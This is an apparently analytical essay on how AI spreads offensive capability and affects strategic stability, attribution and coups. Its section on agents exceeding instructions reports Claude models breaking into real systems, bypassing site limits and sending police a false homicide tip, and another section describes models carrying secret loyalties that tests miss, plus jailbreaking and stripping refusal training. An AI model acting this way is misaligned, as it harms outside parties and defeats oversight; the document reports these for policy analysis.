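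RAND researchers have proposed the opposite approach. Under Mazarr's plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, each would also disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, keep up with the other's progress and prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over an all-out race or limits on AI progress.

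The two camps thus disagree about whether states should fortify data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think a race with heavily protected data centres would cause panic, because rivals could no longer stop a bid for dominance. Mazarr thinks protection would calm both sides, because neither would gain much by attacking. His advice is safer if superintelligence arrives gradually and rivals stay close together. If one state could pull far ahead within months, its rivals would see a fortified data centre as the start of the bid for dominance they fear, and they might attack before it was finished.

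## How AI capability reaches more states, groups and individuals

Export controls and sabotage can slow a rival that is building its own frontier models. They do much less to stop a government or criminal group that only wants to use one, because it can download or steal a model, or buy access to one.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a finished system and can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute.

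Running an open-weight model still requires hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 88 32-gigabyte gaming graphics cards. Most users would have to rent computers, and the cloud company could then see who was paying. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of hacking cloud computers instead of renting them, and running open-weight models there, where AI companies cannot monitor their use. Smaller models need far less hardware, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

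The developer has the best chance to interrupt this route, but only before it releases the model. Before publishing the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). A user with enough computing power might train the skill back in.

### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same overall score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The delay is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, was six to seven months behind.

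| Skill | Date of estimate | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | May 2026 | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Overall | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The October and December estimates cover different skills and models. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, after Epoch AI's estimate. Because Moonshot had weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, the model's overall score probably overstates how dangerous it is.

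The delay also depends on when you measure it, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind.

How far behind open models appear to be also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that some developers train their models on material close to the public questions. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

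It is unclear whether the delay is shrinking. AISI's figure for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. But Epoch AI's overall average was around 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months for the period since January 2026. These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the delay behind the best models in existence may be longer.

### Why a few months matter

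AISI treats the delay as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards. If a hospital needs nine months to replace a vulnerable system, shortening the delay from six months to three increases its exposure from three months to six.

An attacker with early access can use the same months to stockpile flaws. One group in Anthropic's report, GTG-10007, found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the people responsible for fixing them) in one month. At 12 a month, a three-month lead would yield 36 and a six-month lead 72. The flaws remain useful until someone fixes them, even after everyone else has caught up.

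### Falling costs

Lower prices mostly give attackers more attempts. In AISI's tests, a full run at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. On tasks that V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for about 3,600 tasks with V4-Pro or 80 with Opus 4.5.

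Prices near the frontier are also falling. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Even when attempts are cheap, the buyer still has to work out which results are useful. After the maintainers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. No single company or government controls the price of AI, but sellers can turn away suspicious customers, and chip controls can keep computing power scarce in some countries.

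### Distillation

A company distils a rival's model by training its own model to imitate the rival model's answers and, if it can extract them, the steps of reasoning behind them. It does not get the rival model's weights. Anthropic disrupted such campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese companies in 2026 and published the number of exchanges for five of them, where an exchange is one request and Claude's answer.

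| Company | Exchanges, at least | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The periods differ too much for the totals to rank the companies fairly. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high. The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, got transcripts through intermediaries. SenseTime bought them from data vendors, while MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, apparently to collect the exchanges of the reseller's users.

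Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training. This let Anthropic see material that those customers would not have sent to an American company. It included login details for a Russian government database and surveillance records of one person in Chengdu, from a user who Anthropic thinks was linked to the Chinese military. A state that relies on covert access to a rival's model may expose its own secrets to that rival.

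The counts are a poor measure of how much the companies gained, since some exchanges served only to answer customers or clean data. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentator relays Moonshot's reply that Kimi K3 improved because of its original design, and adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic strengthened its defences. The second argument is weak, because exchanges collected by July could still have helped a model released in October. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its product.

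Zhipu's campaign shows how companies can use distillation to build open-weight models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and turned to another American company's best model. GLM-5.3 then became the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity ranking, though this doesn't prove that the copied skills put it there. When a company distils a model and publishes the result, everyone who downloads it gets whatever skills the company copied, without the original model's safeguards.

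A company that distils another developer's model still needs chips and engineers to train its own. AI developers can block suspicious accounts, but this works slowly against a large company. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second set.

### Public agent tools

The Chinese group GTG-1002 had to build its own attack software in 2025, but attackers can now download much of this kind of software for free. Google has also seen attackers use PentAGI and CAIRN, two public tools similar to ARTEX, against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia.

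These tools do not include stolen passwords, knowledge of the target or a buyer for the data. Sites that host the code could remove it, but copies would remain, and legitimate testers want the same tools. An AI company can cut off attackers only if they connect the tools to a model on the company's servers.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the most automated case so far. It involved exploit_agent, a system that combined frontier models with models on the attackers' own machines. Google described this as the first time attackers had automated both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop". As recently as September, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

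Otto describes the attack as automated from end to end, a stronger claim than Google makes. A person still had to set up the system, and one of its files included instructions on where to enter access keys. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google calls the attackers Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, but it doesn't name a group or state. Comments in Russian are weak evidence of a link to the Russian government, since many criminals speak Russian and anyone can copy code.

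### Stolen access keys

AI companies give customers keys, long codes that let their programs use a model. Someone who steals a key can use a frontier model, and the computing power needed to run it, at the owner's expense. The thief is also harder to identify, because the activity appears to come from the owner.

In the GTG-50029 case, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) working alone in the spring of 2026 used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, at least four of them through a previously undocumented flaw in website software. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

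The hacktivist also built a search engine covering tens of millions of rows of data, some from earlier leaks, and published it on the dark web so that anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement. Anthropic considers this one of the clearest cases of AI-assisted programming used for a mass attack on privacy. But Anthropic does not report how skilled the hacktivist was beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much Claude made up for skills the hacktivist lacked.

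A stolen API key works only until its owner or the AI company cancels it, and it gives access only to models the owner can use. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

### Commercial vendors and state assistance

A buyer can also pay someone else to supply the skill. Israel's NSO Group sold its Pegasus phone spyware to governments that probably could not have built it. The buyer gets results without learning how to produce them, but depends on the seller for updates. The seller's home government can block sales by refusing export licences. BBS's Malaysian election platform is a similar commercial service, but for influence rather than spying.

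The criminal market is less reliable. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as having its own model, relies on commercial models that its operators have jailbroken. The developers of those models could cut off its access. A group called GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, but the service it sold ran a different model and stole customers' Anthropic credentials.

States can give their allies and proxies things that are hard to buy. In April 2025 the US State Department accused Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, of supporting attacks by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that had been firing on ships in the Red Sea. The company denied it. A state could also lend a proxy computing power, analysts or a model trained for hacking, but there is little public evidence that states have done this. Sponsors have reason to hold back because a proxy might leak or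 resell what it receives. The proxy also depends on its sponsor, which can end the help at any time.

### GTG-10007 and automated flaw research

Finding new flaws in well-made software has long required experts, who are scarce. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators probably based in Changsha, used Claude agents to do much of this work around the clock. The agents examined security products, suggested possible flaws, and wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's lab. They found several previously unknown flaws in one major security product and produced working exploits for several families of network equipment.

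Two of the operators were undergraduates with relevant training. Both were studying in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another company. With AI, a few people with some training could do the work of a larger and more senior team, but the case is poor evidence that people with no training could do the same.

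The group targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It stole student data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic calls this espionage. Thirteen of the group's agents regularly collected public material that would interest a state, such as American military contract notices. Yet the operators focused their hands-on work on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign espionage team. Anthropic does not show that any agency directed them, and they may have been contractors or students building a portfolio.

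### Help with mass-casualty weapons

Mitre warns about "empowered nonexperts", people who could not make a biological or other mass-casualty weapon without AI. Anthropic's five biological cases instead involve trained scientists who got around its restrictions to use Claude for research with medical and potentially harmful applications. Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. In one case, its safeguards pushed a researcher onto older, weaker models that gave mostly clerical help. In another, a service that supplied covert access was running again within days of a ban.

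A controlled trial published in 2026 tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

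AI seems to help more with planning than with practical work. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, participants who used Claude Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Both trials used 2025 models, and current models are much more capable, so the trials cannot rule out a large effect now.

The people who would benefit most from AI may be those with some training and money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both, along with its own laboratories, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Its biological attacks failed, and an AI system that could diagnose mistakes would have been more useful to Aum than to a novice with no laboratory. AI companies can interrupt such a group, and suppliers of dangerous materials and equipment can also do so by checking who is buying.

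### What states keep

Anthropic argues that AI has "leveled the playing field" and that criminals and states now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. The GTG-50029 case supports this for break-ins at weakly defended targets. In that case, one person got into a third of the targets, while CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at under 5 percent of the targets of Vapor Panda, the China-based group that used ARTEX. However, political parties are usually easier to break into than foreign ministries, and the two companies may have counted targets differently. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how many lone hackers tried and failed.

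States also have better intelligence than individuals. Vapor Panda could draw on access keys from old leaks, and a government can combine stolen mail with satellite images, intercepted calls and human sources. An individual depends mostly on what is public or for sale, and may not know which stolen files matter.

Even when a state and a small group have the same model, the state can run more copies of it. At Epoch AI's figure of $1,000 per browser exploit, $10,000 would buy ten exploits and $10 million would buy 10,000. The state would run out of suitable flaws long before it reached 10,000, so spending a thousand times as much would get it less than a thousand times as many exploits. It could spend the remaining money on checking results, attacking other software, or training its own models.

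Attackers with a protected base can keep operating after they are identified. The FBI has publicly blamed North Korea's hackers for thefts worth billions, but it can't arrest them in North Korea. A lone hacker in a country whose police cooperate with foreign investigators may have to stay hidden for years, and a single mistake can end the operation.

Individuals and states differ most in what they can do with a successful cyberattack. The hacktivist behind GTG-50029 could publish stolen data, whereas a state can use stolen drone designs to prepare its air defences, or follow a blackout with an invasion. Smaller states may therefore gain more from AI than individuals. They already have police, territory and an army, and often lack only the skilled hackers and analysts that AI can partly replace.

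These advantages are less reassuring when it comes to people who only want to extort money or cause harm. An extortionist needs to frighten only one victim, and someone intent on mass killing doesn't need to follow up a successful attack.

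## Companies, contractors and factions inside a country

Many organisations hold a state's money, weapons and intelligence, and they do not always obey the government. On September 18, 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a Japanese-owned railway line in Manchuria, blamed Chinese soldiers and used the explosion as a pretext to conquer the region. The cabinet in Tokyo had not ordered the attack and could not stop the conquest.

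Those officers needed thousands of soldiers to follow them. A small faction with AI agents could attack a rival's networks with hardly anyone's help.

### Starting, blocking and enlarging operations

Contractors and proxies can start operations that nobody ordered. In 2025 American prosecutors indicted employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, alleging that the company charged Chinese security agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sometimes broke in before it had a buyer. If an inbox sells for $10,000 and one attempt in 20 succeeds, an attempt is profitable only if it costs less than $500. If AI agents cut the cost to $50, attempts are profitable at any success rate above 1 in 200. A contractor could then afford to try many more targets, including some that its government would rather leave alone during a negotiation.

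AI developers and other technology companies can block military operations. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter, quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, asking the company to cancel its work on Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, because he feared escalation.

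Companies can also mislead their own governments. An AI developer that wants public money or lighter regulation has reason to exaggerate a rival country's progress in AI, and a defence contractor has reason to overstate how well its software works. A minister who believes both might wrongly conclude that an attack is urgent and easy, and approve it.

Patriotic volunteers can make a conflict bigger than their government wants, and the government can't easily stop them if it wants a ceasefire. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's government called for volunteer hackers, and their Telegram channel soon had about 300,000 subscribers. Most could do little more than flood Russian websites with traffic. With AI agents, some could steal or destroy data, much as the lone hacktivist behind GTG-50029 stole data from political parties.

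A government's agencies compete for budgets and credit, and often hide their work from each other. In 2016 CrowdStrike found that two Russian groups, apparently unaware of each other, had broken into the network of the US Democratic National Committee. A victim in that position may mistake two agencies' duplicated work for a coordinated campaign.

Agencies can distort intelligence too. Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, found that agency staff had presented intercepts selectively to support the false claim that North Vietnam attacked American ships on August 4, 1964. Language models could make this easier. Jensen and colleagues found that models often change their advice when asked again, so an official who wants a particular answer can keep asking until the model gives it.

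### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November, although a federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

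The dispute was about Anthropic's limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited both uses but allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not shut it down, so it had only the contract to enforce these limits.

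In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

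On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or consider treating it as essential and using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude, so its targeting software was reportedly still using the model when the war on Iran began on February 28.

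The government's main justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and accused the company of demanding an "approval role" in military decisions. The California court found that Anthropic could do nothing to a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Michael based the "approval role" charge on a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. If this is accurate, it is the best evidence for the government's fear that a private company could veto military decisions, though Anthropic may have meant it as a concession.

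Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reasoning | The government punished a critic, gave no prior hearing and had no basis for expecting sabotage | Weighing the risks of new technology is the Secretary's responsibility |

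In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

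The two rulings are compatible because the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, while the August ruling rejected a much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

The courts disagreed more deeply about what counts as a risk. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that applies to every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. The only reason left to treat Claude differently was the government's distrust of Anthropic. That distrust is relevant because a developer decides how to train a model before delivering it, and the buyer's tests might miss something. The dispute is over how much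 evidence a government needs before acting on it.

The Pentagon sped up its switch to other suppliers without waiting for the case to end (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

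The request for review by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to accept the request because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

### Company limits and elected government

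The case for government control rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon in the appeals case. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly argued that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The case is also practical, because if several suppliers each impose different limits, commanders may not know what their own forces can do in a crisis.

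Defenders of companies' limits on how their AI is used argue that a developer has tested its model and knows how it fails, much as an aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing breaks. They also argue that a limit on autonomous killing might prevent a mistake that starts a war. They add that the law changes slowly, so a use can be lawful only because no legislature has considered it yet, and that voters can hardly hold leaders accountable for military uses of AI they never hear about.

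The two sides are closer than their language suggests. The California court said that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and AFPI says that a company is free to walk away. They disagree mainly about whether the government may also punish the company. A commander can plan around a limit that both sides agree on in advance, but a decision made by phone during an operation gives rivals one more person whose intentions they have to guess.

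### AI-enabled coups

People who seize power illegally need many others to cooperate. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted to end martial law within three hours. The Constitutional Court later credited citizens who resisted, and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

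In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make coups easier by replacing the people who might refuse to take part. A head of state could staff the army and civil service with AI systems that follow the leader's orders even when they are illegal. Someone who controls a model's training could give it a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and the model could pass this loyalty on to models it helps to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons without recruiting experts who might expose them.

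Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, each with a 90 percent chance of going along. The chance that all 20 do is about 12 percent. If obedient AI replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 59 percent. This assumes that the commanders decide independently, which they rarely do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers tend to join whichever side they expect to win. An army of obedient machines would lead them to expect the plotters to win.

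Davidson and colleagues count company executives, as well as presidents and generals, among those who might plot a coup, so neither side's position in the Pentagon dispute fully protects against one. Letting a company decide how the state may use its models gives its executives power, while officials who can demand a model without limits have one fewer refusal to overcome. The researchers favour safeguards that bind everyone, such as models that refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks.

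Several things make an AI-enabled coup less likely. No country has yet handed over enough of its army or civil service to AI for a coup to succeed without people. The United States has several competing AI developers, so corrupting one company's model would not give a plotter control of the others. Legislatures control budgets, and courts can overrule ministers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, and retired military officers filed court briefs supporting Anthropic. But a court order works only if officials carry it out, so this check also weakens as software replaces those officials.

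### How instability at home reaches rivals

On January 8, 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was stable. He had made a similar call in October 2020, because intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an American attack. Milley later told the Senate that he had coordinated the calls with civilian officials, but critics accused him of exceeding his authority, and calls meant to reassure China raised doubts about who spoke for the United States.

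A coup in a nuclear state would be more frightening. In August 1991 Soviet plotters held Mikhail Gorbachev in his holiday home for three days and cut him off from the nuclear command system. Foreign governments had to work out who could order a launch. If the plotters had used AI, those governments would also have had to guess who controlled the military's software, and software secretly designed to serve one faction might show no visible sign of it. A rival state that expected the winners to be hostile might be tempted to launch a preventive attack while the country's armed forces were divided.

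Insecure leaders can also start conflicts abroad to win support at home. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, days after large protests against them. AI gives such leaders easier ways to provoke a rival, though a secret cyberattack would do little to rally the public.

### AI agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent may act outside its instructions even if every person follows theirs. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside organisations' websites, including some run by federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and got around restrictions on public data. One sent the police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic informed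 the White House and the agencies and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models including Claude Mythos 5 gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic considered these cases less severe than some earlier ones.

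If one of those systems had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its investigators would have seen an American company's model breaking in from American servers. They might also have known of reports that the NSA uses Mythos. They would have thought it at least as likely that Washington had ordered the break-in as that a test had been badly configured.

A model's behaviour offers some clues about whether an intrusion was an accident or espionage. Anthropic found that in the security-test incidents its models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and did not hide evidence. A spy would normally hide the evidence and return for more. But Vapor Panda's noisy agents show that real espionage can be careless too, and an accident that exposed secret files would look like successful espionage. Governments also cannot rely on agents to stop when they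 notice something is wrong. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked.

Investigators may learn more from the developer's response. Suppose they initially put the chance that a government ordered the intrusion at 30 percent, and that developers promptly disclose the intrusion and share their records in 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of ordered attacks. Prompt disclosure would then lower the estimate to about 3 percent, and silence would raise it to about 50 percent. If states learned to fake such disclosures in 40 percent of ordered attacks, disclosure would lower the estimate only to 22 percent.

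Disclosure also has to be fast, because many international crises are over in less than two months. Police in Philadelphia complained of a two-month delay before anyone detected and reported the false tip, Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026.

Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the actions of its own agencies, even when they exceed their instructions. It is responsible for a private company's actions in fewer cases, mainly when it directed or controlled them or later adopted them as its own. If a military's AI agent attacked the wrong network, blaming the software would therefore be a poor legal defence. An accident during a company's testing would usually not count as an act of the state.

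A government can lose that protection by endorsing the act afterward. When Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it held Iran responsible for the continued occupation after Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it.

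## How more actors change deterrence, attribution and escalation

The spread of AI to more actors affects strategic stability in four ways. An attack in any given year becomes more likely. Each government has more relationships to manage. Victims find it harder to work out who attacked them. Outsiders have more opportunities to provoke a war between two states that both want to avoid one.

### More possible attackers

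Suppose each actor independently has a 1 percent chance of launching a serious attack in a given year. With nine actors, the current number of nuclear-armed states, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 percent. With 90 actors it is about 60 percent.

Who acquires a capability matters more than how many do, because newcomers seldom pose the same risk as the states that worry their neighbours most. If the 81 extra actors each had only a 0.1 percent chance of attacking, the total chance of an attack would rise from 9 percent to 16 percent instead of 60 percent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites research showing that about 5 percent of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of international conflict, and that ten states set off 30 percent of the twentieth century's international crises.

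Actors do not decide independently either. A newly released open-weight model, or a flaw in widely used software, gives many of them the same opportunity at once. If each of the 90 actors has a 0.5 percent chance of attacking in nine years out of ten, and a 5.5 percent chance in the remaining year, the average is still 1 percent. The chance of at least one attack in a randomly chosen year falls from 60 percent to about 43 percent, but in the high-risk year defenders can expect about five attacks, perhaps all using the same flaw.

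### More relationships to manage

Increasing the number of actors from nine to 90 raises the number of pairs from 36 to 4,005. These totals exaggerate the burden on any one government, which would deal with 89 others instead of eight. Most pairs also have no serious dispute, but if 5 percent were hostile, the number of hostile pairs would rise from about two to about 200.

Rivalries also affect each other. India builds up its forces partly because of China, and Pakistan responds to India. If the United States built a system to track China's mobile missile launchers, Russia would worry that the system could track Russian launchers too. Schelling advised two rivals to make both sides' retaliatory forces safer, but this advice is harder to follow when a step that reassures one rival alarms another.

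The US military has a similar problem in cyberspace, where it constantly tracks and disrupts hostile hackers instead of waiting for them to attack, an approach it calls "persistent engagement". The same team cannot follow 50 groups as closely as five. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Lori Reynolds, a former head of the Marine Corps' cyber forces, thinks AI is likely to strain this approach because the military built it around a few sophisticated adversaries.

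### What sophistication used to reveal

Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it, because few others had the people and tools. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible. One of its examples is GTG-50014, a set of criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters. One of them used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another break-in, the attackers used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

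Bayes' rule, which sets out how evidence should change a probability, shows how much information investigators lose when more non-state attacks are sophisticated. In an example with illustrative numbers, states carry out 300 of every 1,000 attacks, so an investigator starts with a 30 percent estimate that a state is responsible. Of the state attacks, 80 percent are sophisticated. The table compares a time when 5 percent of non-state attacks are sophisticated with one when 60 percent are.

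| Share of other attacks that are sophisticated | Sophisticated state attacks | Other sophisticated attacks | Chance that a sophisticated attack came from a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 35 | 240 / 275 = 87% |
| 60% | 240 | 420 | 240 / 660 = 36% |

In the second case, learning that an attack was sophisticated raises the estimate only from 30 percent to 36 percent. The starting estimate may also fall if criminals and hacktivists carry out a larger share of attacks. If states carried out only 15 percent of attacks, the probability that a state was behind a sophisticated one would be 19 percent.

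Other evidence can still help with attribution. Anthropic's assessment of GTG-20006, the apparently Russian espionage group, rests partly on the group's choice of targets and on a Russian-speaking operator who used the name "JackPoterz". Criminals can also be careless. One French-speaking member of GTG-50014 exposed the address of a server used in the attacks and registered a web address that imitated the French police.

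Suppose a clue such as the choice of targets appears in 60 percent of state attacks and 10 percent of others, whether or not they are sophisticated. Finding that clue would raise the estimated probability that a state was responsible from 36 percent to 77 percent. If other attackers imitated the clue in half of their attacks, finding it would raise the estimate only to 41 percent. AI makes it easier to fake some clues, such as the language of comments in code. It helps much less with faking an intercepted order or the testimony of a spy inside the attacker's government. Large intelligence services are more likely to have such evidence, so smaller states may have to rely on what an ally tells them.

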